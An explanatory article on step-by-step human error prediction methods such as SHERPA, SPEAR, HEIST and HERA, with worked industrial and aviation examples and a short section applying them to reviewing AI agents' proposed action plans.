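# SHERPA, HEIST and TAFEI: Predicting Errors Step by Step in Task Sequences, and Their Use on AI-Generated Plans

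## What it means to predict errors from a list of task steps

Human error identification is a group of methods in ergonomics, the study of people at work, for predicting the mistakes a person could make in a task. An analyst breaks the task into small steps and asks, for each one, which errors could realistically happen, what each error would lead to, and whether a later step would let the person correct it. The methods developed in the nuclear and chemical industries and spread to aviation, the military and machines used by the public. These methods include SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), HEIST (Human Error Identification in Systems Tool) and TAFEI (Task Analysis For Error Identification).

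Analysts in this field use "error" without implying blame. *Guidance for Human Error Analysis (HEA)* (Null, Hobbs and colleagues, 2020) follows NASA in defining an error as an action the person did not intend or want, or a failure to carry out a prescribed action within set limits of accuracy, sequence or time, where something unwanted followed or could have followed. Identifying a failure to carry out a prescribed action requires a written account of what the person was supposed to do, so the analysis starts with a description of the task.

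### Why safety analysts wanted predictions

By the Second World War, people knew that a design could lead one operator after another to make the same mistake. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis joined a US Army Air Force laboratory and investigated why the B-17 bomber crash-landed so often. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical, sat side by side, and were used one after the other. Pilots busy with a landing were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one switch and a wedge to the other. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) reports that errors of this kind then virtually disappeared. Anyone with a list of the landing steps and a drawing of the cockpit could have found the problem.

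Until the 1970s, accident investigators concentrated on equipment. Read and colleagues date the change to disasters such as the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977 and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003), in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, trace error identification methods to Three Mile Island, the Bhopal gas release of 1984 and Chernobyl. Chernobyl can hardly have prompted the earliest methods, since it happened in April 1986 and David Embrey published SHERPA the same year, but it must have increased demand for them.

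Chemical companies also had money at stake. The *Introduction* to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for Preventing Human Error in Process Safety* (1994), a book for plant engineers, cites a review of the industry's largest losses up to 1984. Errors made on site were the second-largest cause, accounting for $563 million. A Japanese study of 120 fires between 1968 and 1980 attributed about 45% to human error, or 58% if poor design and wrong materials are included. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as human error. According to the same chapter, the industry had done so little about the problem because engineers and managers tended to believe that human error was inevitable and impossible to predict. Step-by-step error analysis is an attempt to show that it can be predicted.

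### Finding errors and putting numbers on them

Barry Kirwan's textbook *A Guide to Practical Human Reliability Assessment* distinguishes identifying which errors can occur from deciding how likely they are. Null and colleagues make the same distinction. Human reliability analysis and the analysis that NASA requires both begin by defining the tasks and listing the possible errors. Human reliability analysis then assigns probabilities, while the analysis for NASA stays qualitative and is used to decide what to do about each error.

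For years most of the effort went into estimating probabilities, because engineers needed numbers for their fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. *Qualitative and Quantitative Prediction of Human Error in Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the 1994 handbook, calls this emphasis misplaced in many ways. In its example, trucks deliver a flammable liquid to a storage tank, and the accident to avoid is a major release. The main contributor in the original fault tree is a spill during unloading, which occurs when the tank has too little room for the load and the level alarm fails or the operator ignores it. But the operator could also open the wrong valve, because two valves look alike, the labels are poor and the procedure is unclear. If conditions at the plant make that error fairly likely, it becomes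 by far the largest contributor, and the expected rate of major releases rises to about one every three years. Refining the existing probabilities would not have revealed this, because the error was missing from the tree.

Leaving things out of the tree can also make a plant look less safe than it is. An operator who sees liquid escaping from the relief valve and immediately shuts off the truck will usually prevent a major spill, and adding that action to the tree considerably lowers the estimated spill rate.

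Chemical engineers already had a systematic way to look for hazards, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team reviews a plant design using guide words such as "no flow" and "more flow". According to the chapter, HAZOP gives the team no explicit help in finding human causes. A team may dismiss an event as not credible because the hardware failure that would cause it is extremely rare, even though a person could easily cause the same event.

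SHERPA, HEIST and TAFEI mainly identify possible errors. Aviation regulators have settled for a similar approach. Null and colleagues report that, in official advice on cockpit equipment, regulators accept that the probability of a flight crew error usually can't be predicted reliably, so they ask manufacturers to treat it qualitatively.

### Hierarchical task analysis

The usual way to write the task down is hierarchical task analysis (HTA). Stanton (2006) recalls in *Hierarchical task analysis* that its inventors developed it in the 1960s to work out what training people needed. It was first used in steel and petrochemical plants, where older time-and-motion methods did not suit work that was mostly watching and deciding. Annett (2003), one of the inventors, says in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that HTA starts with goals, whereas earlier methods started with a list of activities. In a complex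 job, people reach the same goal in different ways on different days, so a bare list of actions can mislead.

Take the job of replacing a dead bulb in a ceiling lamp:

- 0 Replace the bulb. *HTA plan 0: do 1 to 4 in order; if the lamp stays dark, start again with another bulb.*
  - 1 Make the lamp safe to touch. *HTA plan 1: do 1.1; then do 1.2 if the bulb has only just failed.*
    - 1.1 Switch off at the wall
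    - 1.2 Wait for the bulb to cool
  - 2 Unscrew the old bulb
  - 3 Fit the new bulb. *HTA plan 3: do 3.1, then 3.2.*
    - 3.1 Check that its fitting and wattage suit the lamp
    - 3.2 Screw it in
  - 4 Switch on at the wall and look

Each numbered line is a goal, which either has sub-goals under it or is a bottom-level step. The numbers are only labels, and the order comes from the HTA plans, which are the rules for when to do what. Annett distinguishes fixed sequences, such as HTA plan 3, from rules that depend on a condition, such as the one about the hot bulb, and from plans that require doing two things at once, which would apply here if someone had to steady a ladder throughout.

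Annett also specifies each operation by the circumstances that trigger it, the action, and the feedback that shows the person the goal has been reached. Step 1.1 of the bulb task has no such feedback, which is not obvious from the list alone. The bulb is dead, so the lamp looks the same whether the switch is on or off.

An analyst could keep dividing steps forever, splitting step 3.2 into "grip the bulb", "line up the thread" and so on. In 1967, Annett and his colleague Keith Duncan proposed stopping when *p* × *c* is acceptably small, where *p* is the probability that the person fails at an operation and *c* is the cost of the failure. Fumbling step 2 will probably only break the bulb, so that step doesn't need dividing. Failing at goal 1 could cause an electric shock, so it gets divided even though most people manage it.

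*Analytical Methods for Predicting and Reducing Human Error*, the handbook's chapter on task analysis, applies the rule to a chemical plant. "Charge the reactor" may be enough detail if an error is unlikely or would do little harm. If the operation is critical, the analyst divides it into six steps, starting with making sure the pressure is below 20 pounds per square inch. An HTA plan adds that if the pressure is higher, the worker waits five minutes before going on. With this detail, the analyst can see that the worker might skip the pressure check or might not wait, which "Charge the reactor" doesn't show.

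According to the chapter, the rule has two problems. The first is that both *p* and *c* are hard to estimate. The second is that it is hard to imagine how the parts of an operation might fail until the analyst has divided it, so the decision whether to look closer depends on what a closer look would show. Arithmetic doesn't seem to help with this second problem. In practice, analysts rely on a general judgement of the working conditions and of how much damage an error could do in that part of the plant. Their decision limits the predictions, because they can apply an error list only to the steps they have separated out.

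### One wrong valve

A single example can illustrate most of the vocabulary of error prediction. Null and colleagues break the start-up of a pump into steps: close valve A, open valve B, check the suction source, switch on the pump, bring it up to 3,000 revolutions per minute, then monitor its speed and the flow rate. At the first step, the technician might close valve C, which is next to A, and leave A open.

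The error mode is the observable form of the error, which here is "right action on wrong object". Null and colleagues divide wrong objects into neighbours, lookalikes and unrelated things, and they advise analysts to name the actor, the action and the object. A designer can work with "Technician closes valve C" but not with "loss of situational awareness".

The psychological error mechanism is the supposed mental cause of the error, and several causes could explain what the technician did. The technician may have misread a label, remembered the wrong letter, or reached for C out of habit because they close it every morning. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a better label should help someone who misread the old one but may not help someone who never looked.

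Performance shaping factors are conditions that make an error more or less likely, such as bad lighting, identical handles, a rushed shift or good training. NASA's guidance calls the harmful ones "error-producing conditions", and the chemical engineers' handbook uses the term "performance-influencing factors". Null and colleagues add the narrower idea of an error trap, a set of circumstances that provokes a particular error in a particular task, whoever is doing it. One of their examples is two parts, numbered NTS6132 and NTS1632, that fit the same socket but do different jobs.

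An error is credible if the analyst judges that it could really happen at that step. Closing C is credible if C sits beside A, and much less so if C is in another building. This judgement is the most subjective part of the procedure. Salmon and colleagues warn that different analysts using the same technique on the same task often make different predictions, and that one analyst may judge the same error differently on different days.

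The consequence is what happens if nobody intervenes. Here, the pump starts with A open and sends liquid where it should not go. Analysts often also rate how serious that would be, which is called the error's criticality. Then they look for a recovery step, a later point in the task at which someone could notice and correct the error. Monitoring the flow rate is the obvious candidate, but it comes after the pump is running. If the first few seconds of flow do the damage, the technician will notice the error too late to undo it.

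### Omissions, commissions and bad instructions

An omission is failing to do something the task requires, and a commission is doing something wrong or extra. The valve error includes both, because the person leaves A open and closes C. Omissions are far easier to list, because each step in the breakdown can be omitted, while there is no clear limit to what a person might do instead.

Some older methods hardly deal with errors of commission. An operator action event tree, for instance, follows the response to an event such as a gas leak from a furnace and branches at each task into success or failure, such as whether someone notices the smell and whether they turn off the gas. The tree has no branch for turning off the wrong supply. *Analytical Methods for Predicting and Reducing Human Error* recommends drawing a separate tree for each such action, but the analyst must already have thought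 of the action to do this.

Errors also differ in whether the fault lies in the plan or in its execution. If a technician means to close valve A but closes valve C, the plan was sound but the execution was wrong, which psychologists call a slip. If the technician misdiagnoses the state of the plant, decides to close C, and does so, the plan itself was wrong, and psychologists call this a mistake. The faulty plan can also come from someone else. If the written procedure lists "close valve C" when it should list valve A, a careful worker will close C, and an analyst who only compares actions with the listed steps will find no error.

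The instructions need checking too. Null and colleagues give examples of procedures that lead people into error, such as one that prints a warning after the step it applies to, or one whose first critical step is number 12. Mistakes of diagnosis are harder to predict from a list of steps. According to the handbook's chapter on task analysis, HTA has trouble describing tasks in which the main work is figuring out what is wrong.

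### Plans written by AI systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. Each action is a tool call, which is a request to a program or service with its parameters, such as "delete" and a folder name. An AI-generated plan is a sequence of proposed actions that the agent writes out before any are carried out. An agent asked to free up space on a server might propose to list the largest folders, copy last year's records to an archive, check the copy, and delete the originals. Null and colleagues count any text or graphics intended to guide operators through a task as a procedure. An agent's plan looks much like one, with ordered steps, named objects and sometimes conditions. A reviewer can therefore ask the same kinds of questions about the delete step as an analyst asks about valve A, including whether the agent might delete the wrong folder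 and whether the check on the copy comes early enough to help. The agent may depart from its plan once it starts, as workers depart from procedures, and the plan itself may be bad.

Analysts can identify the credible errors at a step with the help of error lists (as in SHERPA), prompting questions (as in HEIST) or state models (as in TAFEI).

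## SHERPA, 1986 to 1994: an error list for each kind of step

SHERPA gives the analyst a short list of possible errors for each kind of step. David Embrey, a British specialist in human reliability, presented it at a nuclear power conference in Knoxville, Tennessee, in April 1986. Henderson and Hunter (2018), in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*, describe it as a human-error counterpart to the qualitative risk analyses that engineers already made of equipment. British sites that could have a major chemical accident must now review their most dangerous tasks for human error. Henderson and Hunter, who work for Embrey's consultancy, trace most versions of that review back to SHERPA. Human Reliability's *Predicting and Preventing Human Error* also recommends the method to designers of medical devices.

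The first version of SHERPA also required the analyst to name the psychological error mechanism behind each error. Salmon and colleagues report that later versions dropped this requirement, and they list as one of SHERPA's disadvantages that it doesn't explain the mental causes of errors.

Leaving out the causes saves a lot of work, because one error mode can have several, as with the wrong valve. Recording every mode and cause for each step would take too long, so Henderson and Hunter look for the modes first and consider causes only for the errors that matter. Sometimes the cause makes no difference to the remedy. For example, an interlock that stops anyone opening valves out of order works whatever the operator had in mind. Henderson and Hunter think knowing the cause matters more when the existing safeguard only limits the damage after the error.

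### The eight stages

Salmon and colleagues divide SHERPA into eight stages and illustrate them with Chris Baber and Neville Stanton's 1996 analysis of setting a video recorder to record a programme later.

The analyst starts with an HTA, which here has 17 bottom-level steps, from switching the machine on to closing its front cover. In the second stage, the analyst classifies each step as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. In the third, the analyst goes through the error modes for that kind of step, keeps the credible ones, and describes each as it would happen on this machine. Inserting the cassette is an action, and Baber and Stanton found that the credible errors were putting it in the wrong way round and not putting it in.

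In the fourth stage, the analyst describes the consequence of each error. Inserting a cassette the wrong way round could damage the recorder, while a user who forgets to press the "program" button can't go on. In the fifth stage, recovery, the analyst enters the number of a later step at which the user could correct the error, or "None" if there isn't one. For example, the user has to wait five seconds after setting the start time, or the machine won't store it. A user who doesn't wait can recover at the next step, but one who enters the wrong time has no later step at which to correct it and records the wrong programme.

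In the sixth stage, the analyst gives each error a rough probability. "Low" means nobody knows of a case, "medium" that the error has happened before, and "high" that it happens often. The analyst needs records or an experienced worker to choose. A new device has no history, so on a literal reading every error in using it would rate low.

In the seventh stage the analyst marks each error as critical or not, though some later users replaced this rating with graded scales. The team has to define "critical" before it starts. At a plant it usually means injury or substantial damage, but for the video recorder Baber and Stanton counted a missed programme. In Henderson and Hunter's example of unloading a ship, forgetting to remove the pin that locks the loading arm delays the job because the arm won't move, whereas leaving a drain valve open may let the cargo escape.

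Finally, the analyst proposes remedies, which can be changes to equipment, training, procedures or the organisation. They judge each remedy by how well it would prevent the incident, what it would cost, whether users would accept it and whether it is feasible. Baber and Stanton's remedy for the forgotten "program" button is to remove the step. Salmon and colleagues point out that remedies found this way stay close to the existing design. An analyst who studies the steps of programming a recorder may improve the buttons but is unlikely to invent a recorder that needs no programming.

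### The 24 error modes

The full list has ten error modes for actions, six for checks, three each for retrieval and communication, and two for selection. The examples below come from the job of changing a light bulb.

| Family | Error modes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | A1 too long or too short; A2 at the wrong time; A3 in the wrong direction; A4 too much or too little; A5 misaligned; A6 right operation, wrong object; A7 wrong operation, right object; A8 left out; A9 left unfinished; A10 both operation and object wrong | Someone stops turning the new bulb before it makes contact (A9) |
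| Checking | C1 left out; C2 left unfinished; C3 right check, wrong object; C4 wrong check, right object; C5 at the wrong time; C6 both check and object wrong | They read the wattage on the old bulb and think they have checked the new one (C3) |
| Retrieval | R1 information not obtained; R2 wrong information obtained; R3 information retrieval incomplete | They misremember the highest wattage the lamp can take (R2) |
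| Communication | I1 information not communicated; I2 wrong information communicated; I3 information communication incomplete | They don't tell the rest of the household to leave the wall switch alone (I1) |
| Selection | S1 selection omitted; S2 wrong selection made | They pick a bulb with the wrong fitting out of the drawer (S2) |

Every family has a code for leaving something out, but the list covers extra actions less well. Doing a step twice has no separate code, so the analyst would have to put it under "too much". An action that belongs to no step could arguably go under A10, but the procedure would not prompt the analyst to think of it.

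Classifying the steps first saves a great deal of work. Trying all 24 modes on all 17 steps of the video recorder task would mean considering 408 combinations. Baber and Stanton coded 13 of the steps as actions, one as a check, one as a selection and two as communications, which leaves 13 × 10 + 6 + 2 + 2 × 3 = 144. They judged 21 of these credible. Their reasons for leaving errors out of the table are not always obvious. For example, the user finds the channel by pressing "up" or "down", and the only error in the table for these buttons is failing to press them, although pressing once too often would also leave the machine on the wrong channel.

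Tasks in a chemical plant are far longer than this. Henderson and Hunter have found that a team that goes through every error mode for every step can be too demoralised to think properly by the time it reaches the important actions. They prefer to ask the team for the worst things that could go wrong in a part of the task, code the answers, and then use the error list to prompt for anything missing.

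### Errors in the HTA plan

A worker can carry out every step correctly and still make an error by doing the steps at the wrong time or in the wrong situation. The 1994 handbook for chemical engineers contains a version of the method called Predictive Human Error Analysis, which has the same 24 modes under slightly different names and adds two codes for such errors. P1 is "plan preconditions ignored" and P2 is "incorrect plan executed", where "plan" means the HTA plan.

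Analysts can apply this version at three levels: the preconditions of the HTA plan, the HTA plan itself, and individual steps. For example, when filling a road tanker with chlorine, a worker who starts with a tanker that isn't empty has ignored a precondition. A worker who should check the tanker every 20 minutes but checks it hourly has broken a rule in the HTA plan. Closing the wrong valve is an error at an individual step.

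Two years earlier, Embrey (1992), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Prediction of Human Error in Safety Assessments*, had listed four plan errors. The worker could execute an incorrect plan, a correct plan that did not suit the situation, the right plan too early or too late, or the right plan in the wrong order. The handbook's shorter list has no separate code for wrong order, though this is surely a common error.

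The handbook's explanation of its codes also seems to be left over from the older list. Embrey gave outdated procedures and poor training as causes of P1, which then meant "incorrect plan". *Qualitative and Quantitative Prediction of Human Error in Risk Assessment* gives the same causes for P1, but they fit less well there, because a worker with an outdated procedure may respect every precondition in it.

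A plan error makes more work for the analyst, who has to consider the consequences of both the task the worker neglects and the unnecessary one the worker does instead. In Embrey's example, an operator sees the pressure rising in a reactor, thinks an outlet pipe is blocked, and tries to clear it. The actual cause is that impurities have started a reaction that gives off heat, and the reactor may over-pressurise if nobody deals with the reaction. The operator could clear the pipe without making any of the 24 errors on the list.

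Embrey recommends applying the error list to whole tasks as well as single steps. An analyst who looks only at steps such as opening valves won't record that someone might omit the entire task or do it too late. Likewise, a worker might carefully check that a tanker is empty, but check the wrong tanker.

### What SPEAR adds

Embrey and the handbook both place Predictive Human Error Analysis inside a larger procedure called SPEAR (System for Predictive Error Analysis and Reduction). Salmon and colleagues call SPEAR almost an exact replica of SHERPA. The main difference they see is that SPEAR includes performance shaping factors, which the analyst considers before looking for errors. Embrey prefers to call them performance *influencing* factors, because the conditions don't produce errors by themselves but interact with tendencies people already have, such as limited memory.

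In the chlorine example, the analyst rates these factors from 1 to 9. Time stress and distractions both score 7, where 1 would be ideal. Training scores 8 and the written procedures 5, where 9 would be ideal. The analyst uses the ratings to judge which errors are credible and to identify remedies for the job as a whole, such as giving the operator more time.

SPEAR also includes a stage for choosing which tasks to analyse, which the comparison with SHERPA leaves out. In the 1994 version, the analyst gives each task a score from 1 to 5 for the severity of the hazard, for how far the task could release it, and for how often people do the task. The scores go into a formula:

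Task criticality index = (severity × release × frequency − 1) / 124

The index is 0 for a task that scores 1 on everything and 1 for a task that scores 5 on everything. Because the scores are multiplied, a rare task with severe consequences can rank below a task with middling scores. A task with the highest scores for severity and release but the lowest for frequency gets (25 − 1)/124, or about 0.19, while a task that scores 3 on everything gets (27 − 1)/124, or about 0.21. Henderson and Hunter criticize scoring systems in general because complex tasks can score highly even when they have nothing to do with a major accident. They start from the known hazards of the site and look for the tasks connected with each one.

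Embrey's 1992 version replaces the formula with a decision table. If an error could have serious consequences and working conditions are poor, the analyst continues even if the task is rare. If conditions are good, the analyst continues only if the consequences are serious and the task is frequent. Frequency matters because small probabilities add up. If a critical error happens once in 10,000 loading operations, and workers load tankers 5,000 times a year across several sites, the company can expect a major accident every two years.

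After listing the errors, the analyst puts the serious ones into a fault tree or an event tree and, if the risk assessment needs numbers, estimates their probabilities. As well as task failure, SPEAR covers other harm that an error may cause, whether the task fails or succeeds. For example, a worker may connect pipes in a way that works for the current job but causes an accident when another process that uses the same pipes starts up.

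### Filling a chlorine tanker

Embrey and the handbook both work through the filling of a chlorine tanker. The HTA has five main tasks: park the tanker and check its documents, prepare it, fill it, stop the filling and release the tanker, and complete the records. The analysis omits the first and last because neither exposes anyone directly to a hazardous substance. Embrey warns that such screening can overlook indirect effects. There may be one here, since errors in the documents could presumably affect a proposed remedy for a later error, which is to check the tanker's registration number and unladen weight by computer.

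While the tanker fills, the operator has to stay within earshot and check it every 20 minutes. When the initial weight alarm sounds, the operator attends the tanker for the last two or three tons, cancels the alarm and remains at the controls. When the final alarm sounds, the operator cancels it and closes the supply valve at the target weight.

The table gives five of the predicted errors. The first comes from Embrey's paper, the last from the 1994 handbook, and the other three appear in both. Both sources use the older code O8 for an omitted operation, which is coded A8 here.

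| Step | Error | Recovery | Consequence | Some proposed remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 Verify that the tanker is empty | C1: operator omits the check | None | Chlorine escapes when the operator opens the valve | Confirm by unladen weight; fit a pressure gauge |
| 2.3 Enter the target weight | R2: operator enters the wrong weight | "On check" | Tanker overfills before the alarm sounds | Have someone else validate the weight; set the alarms automatically |
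| 3.2.3 Attend the tanker for the last 2–3 tons | A8: operator fails to attend | Step 3.2.5 | Tanker overfills if nobody notices the alarm within ten minutes | Allow time in the work schedule; repeat the alarm elsewhere; stop loading if nobody responds |
| 3.2.5 Cancel the final weight alarm | A8: operator takes it for the initial alarm | None | Tanker overfills | Give the two alarms completely different tones |
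| 4.1.3 Close the tanker valve | A8: operator leaves the valve open | Step 4.2.1 | The pressure check at 4.2.1 fails to detect pressure | Fit a valve position indicator; have someone else check |

In the first row, the operator skips a check, and no later step before the valve opens shows that the tanker still contains chlorine. One remedy is easy because the HTA already has a step for weighing the tanker, so the operator only has to compare the result with the unladen weight.

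In the second row, the alarm works as designed but uses the wrong number. The recovery entry, "on check", doesn't identify any step. If nobody is assigned to check the weight, the entry is little better than "none", which may be why one remedy is for a second person to validate the weight.

The third row does include a recovery step, since an operator who misses the first alarm may still respond to the final one at step 3.2.5. The fourth row describes an operator who hears the final alarm, thinks it is the first, and lets the filling continue. There is no recovery from this error because no further alarm will sound. An operator who missed the first alarm is especially likely to make this second error at the recovery step, because the final alarm is the first one they have heard. The table lists the errors one at a time, so the analyst has to notice the connection.

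The last row has a problem too. It gives step 4.2.1, venting and purging the lines, as the point of recovery from the open valve. But according to the consequence column, the open valve would prevent the pressure check in that step from working. If the consequence is right, the analyst shouldn't count on the recovery.

### Disagreements over the code

The analysts coded "enter the target weight" as retrieval. The video recorder task has a similar step, "set start time", but Baber and Stanton coded its errors as communication (I1 if the user enters no time, I2 if they enter the wrong one). Both steps involve entering a number into a machine, which an ordinary user might well call an action. Salmon and colleagues give pressing a button as an example of an action and talking to another party as an example of communication. Embrey defines communication as the transfer of information between people,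 so it is an odd choice for a video recorder.

The code given to a step affects which errors the analyst will think of. Communication has only three error modes, while action has ten, including "right operation on wrong object", which might lead the analyst to think that the user could change the finish time by mistake. If the step were coded as retrieval, the analyst would think about the programme guide, where the user could have read the wrong line.

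The 1994 chapter reduces this problem by having the analyst rule out the families that clearly don't apply and consider all the rest. The analyst could then keep the retrieval, communication and action errors for "Set start time", but would have to consider 16 modes instead of Baber and Stanton's three.

The code for the confused alarm at step 3.2.5 is also debatable. It marks an omitted operation, but the operator may well cancel the alarm as the step requires. They then omit the next step, closing the supply valve, because they have the wrong information about which alarm is sounding, so another analyst could reasonably have chosen R2.

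### The calibration study of 1987

In 1987, Murgatroyd and Tait published a validation study of Predictive Human Error Analysis on an equipment calibration task. The handbook reports that the method predicted 98% of the errors with serious consequences that people had made in the task over five years. This is impressive, but it would be weaker evidence for the method if the analysts had already heard about the errors from the staff.

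The study also compared two analysts who examined the same task independently. Of the 60 errors they identified, 42 (70%) appeared in both analyses. Differences in the analysts' knowledge of the equipment accounted for 11 of the other 18, and different interpretations of the procedures accounted for five. Better definitions of the error modes would probably have removed few of these disagreements. Giving both analysts the same knowledge of the equipment would have helped more.

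The 98% figure doesn't measure the method's false alarms, which are predicted errors that people do not make. Suppose the task had 20 steps and an analyst predicted all 24 modes at every step. The 480 predictions would include nearly every error in the records, but a plant manager couldn't use them. To distinguish a good analysis from this one, the study would also have to report how many predicted errors never happened.

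Even that number would be hard to interpret. If people make a certain error once every ten years on average, at random times, there is about a 61% chance that it won't happen in a particular five-year period. A correct prediction of that error would therefore usually look like a false alarm after five years. Plant records may also omit errors that workers noticed and corrected before anything happened. In tests from 1996 onwards, researchers avoided some of these difficulties by watching many people use the same machine.

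## HEIST and other question-based techniques, 1988 to 2002

SHERPA's error list works best when the operator already knows what to do. It doesn't cover the error in Embrey's reactor example, where the operator mistakes a dangerous reaction for a blocked pipe. To predict that error, an analyst has to consider how operators notice a problem, work out its cause and decide how to respond. Between 1988 and 2002, several researchers tried to help analysts by giving them questions to ask about a task, or by filling gaps in the error list. Barry Kirwan, who published HEIST in 1994, worked on three of these techniques.

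### Kirwan's reviews of 1992 and 1998

Kirwan compared several error identification techniques in 1992. Salmon and colleagues say there were six in one place and five in another, but both accounts put SHERPA first. Kirwan recommended using it together with expert judgement. The comparison relied on ratings by expert users, who can rate a technique highly even if it predicts few real errors.

Kirwan published a larger review in 1998. According to *Human error identification techniques for risk assessment of high risk systems*, a short entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, he sorted 38 approaches by type and then assessed which were viable. Salmon and colleagues report that he used fourteen criteria and found only nine of the 38 to be both publicly available and of practical use. The nine included SHERPA and a version of HAZOP for human error, but not TAFEI or HEIST, which Kirwan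 himself had published four years earlier.

Kirwan also concluded that no single technique had everything an assessment needed, and suggested using several together. One proposed set combined SHERPA and HAZOP with tools for predicting wrong diagnoses, such as the confusion matrix. In a confusion matrix, the analyst lists a plant's possible faults as both the rows and the columns of a table, then marks the pairs that operators might mistake for each other. For example, operators might confuse a blocked pipe with an unwanted reaction because both raise the pressure.

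Kirwan had already argued in 1994 that using several methods together gives more accurate predictions. A combination should find more of the real errors, because one method can pick up what another misses. But each method also adds its own false alarms, so accuracy improves only if the extra real errors outweigh them.

### HEIST's eight tables

HEIST consists of eight tables of questions. The analyst writes an HTA, decides which kind or kinds of behaviour each task step involves, and goes through the questions in the matching tables. Kirwan based the tables on Jens Rasmussen's distinction between practised skills, learned rules and reasoning from knowledge. They cover the stages of an operator's work, from noticing a signal to carrying out a procedure. The examples here show how someone might handle Embrey's reactor correctly.

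| HEIST table | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Activation/detection | The operator notices the pressure alarm |
| Observation/data collection | They read the pressure and temperature |
| Identification of system state | They realise that a reaction is giving off heat |
| Interpretation | They work out that the pressure will keep rising |
| Evaluation | They weigh losing the batch against damaging the reactor |
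| Goal selection/task definition | They decide to cool the reactor |
| Procedure selection | They choose the emergency cooling procedure |
| Procedure execution | They open the cooling valve |

Embrey's operator makes the error at the third row. Clearing the pipe would be a sensible goal if the pipe were blocked, so an analyst who considered only the last row would find no error. HEIST can direct the analyst to the third row only if the HTA has a step for it. An HTA copied from a written procedure may begin with opening the valve, so the analyst would have to add steps for the operator's thinking before that.

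Each question has a code made up of letters for the table, a letter for a performance shaping factor and the question's number in the series. The six factors are time (T), interface (I), training and experience (E), procedures (P), task organisation (O) and task complexity (C). PET1, for example, is the first question about time in the procedure execution table. Each table also lists the error modes each question could reveal, their possible causes and some remedies. Salmon and colleagues reproduce four of the questions from the procedure execution table.

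| Code | Question | Error modes | Some possible causes | Some remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PET1 | "Could the operator fail to carry out the act in time?" | Omission | Too little time; poor coordination within the crew | Team training; better equipment design |
| PET2 | "Could the operator carry out the task too early?" | Action too early | Poor sense of time; poor coordination | Displays that show the time; supervision |
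| PEP1 | "Could the operator carry out the task inadequately?" | Poor quality; wrong action; omission | Misperception; memory failure | Prompt feedback; a chance to correct the error |
| PEP2 | Could the operator lose track of where they are in the procedure, or leave out an item? | Omission; poor quality | Interruption; lapse of attention; missing cue | Checks within the procedure |

PEP2 is the most useful of the four because it describes a situation that the analyst can picture. Someone interrupted at step 6 of a long procedure may well resume at step 8. SHERPA's "operation omitted" covers the same error but doesn't prompt the analyst to think of the interruption. PEP1 is so broad that the answer is nearly always yes. PET1 classes an action that comes too late as an omission, which makes sense when there is a firm deadline, but not for an action like closing a leaking valve, which is still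 worth doing ten minutes late.

The causes in the tables include psychological error mechanisms, which later versions of SHERPA left out. The tables list these mechanisms in the same column as faults in the system, such as too little time, so the analyst considers both before choosing a remedy.

### Dialling an airspeed of 190

Salmon and colleagues apply HEIST to landing an Airbus A320 at New Orleans with the automatic landing system. At step 3.2.2 of their HTA, the pilot slows the aircraft by turning the speed knob until the display shows 190 knots. They class this step as procedure execution, so the analyst takes the table for that behaviour and asks each of its questions about the knob, including whether the pilot could turn it too late or too early. Their published extract records two credible errors.

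In the first, under PEP3, the pilot acts on the wrong object by dialling 190 with another knob, such as the heading knob. The suggested causes are that the pilot reaches for the wrong place, confuses the alternatives, or is misled by their similarity. The aircraft keeps its speed and turns towards a heading of 190 degrees. Since 190 is a possible value for both speed and heading, limiting the values each knob accepts wouldn't prevent the error. HEIST's remedies are better-designed controls and displays, training and clear labels.

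Under PEP4, the pilot uses the correct knob but enters the wrong speed. They might misread the number or enter a familiar value instead of the one they intended. The remedies are training, procedures that include a check, and prompt feedback.

Kirwan's method requires the analyst to note whether the pilot could recover from each error, but the extract has no column for this. The omission matters because a pilot who has turned the heading knob may notice the aircraft turning, while one who has set the speed slightly wrong may notice nothing until the next check.

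Kirwan suggested that a single analyst could use HEIST, even without being an expert on the system, but Salmon and colleagues think the analyst needs a background in human factors or psychology. Terms such as "stereotype takeover" and "topographic misorientation" support their view, and choosing between such causes also seems to require some knowledge of the cockpit.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Human Error Investigation Software Tool (HEIST)* (2007) is software for investigating accidents on US railroads. It has the same name as Kirwan's tables but is unrelated to them.

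### HERA's goal and plan errors

Kirwan followed the 1998 review's advice and proposed HERA (Human Error and Recovery Assessment), a set of methods for the British nuclear industry. Salmon and colleagues describe HERA as having nine overlapping modules. The team first decides how thorough to be. A new and hazardous plant where operators have critical roles needs the full analysis, while an older plant with a clean record and minor roles for operators needs less.

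The error analysis starts with the task as a whole. The team asks whether operators could finish it too late, omit it, do only part of it or do the wrong task, and whether some other failure could interfere. If every answer is no, the analysis stops. In Kirwan's hypothetical example, operators have to restore power and cooling to a nuclear reactor. If they take too long, the core starts to degrade, but reconnecting the electricity grid could still allow recovery. If they also fail to make sure that the reactor has shut down, the core may melt, and the entry in the recovery column is "None".

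The team then asks twelve questions about goals and twelve about plans. One question, for example, is whether operators could end up with no goal because they have too much conflicting information or disagree among themselves. HERA has seven goal errors and ten plan errors:

- **Goals:** no goal, wrong goal, inadequate goal, delayed goal, too many goals, conflicting goals, and a goal outside the procedures.
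- **Plans:** no plan, wrong plan, incomplete plan, inadequate plan, plan sequence error, and failures to communicate, coordinate, initiate, execute or terminate the plan.

These lists cover many more plan errors than the two in the chemical engineers' handbook. An operator who keeps filling a tanker after it reaches the target weight could be classed as failing to terminate the plan. Two operators who each think the other is watching the tanker have failed to coordinate the plan.

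However, HERA uses "plan" in two senses. The team is supposed to look for these errors in the HTA plans, but an HTA plan exists as soon as the analyst writes it down, so "no plan" has to mean that the operators haven't decided what to do. An analyst needs to distinguish the two senses because operators can have a clear plan of their own that contradicts the HTA plan.

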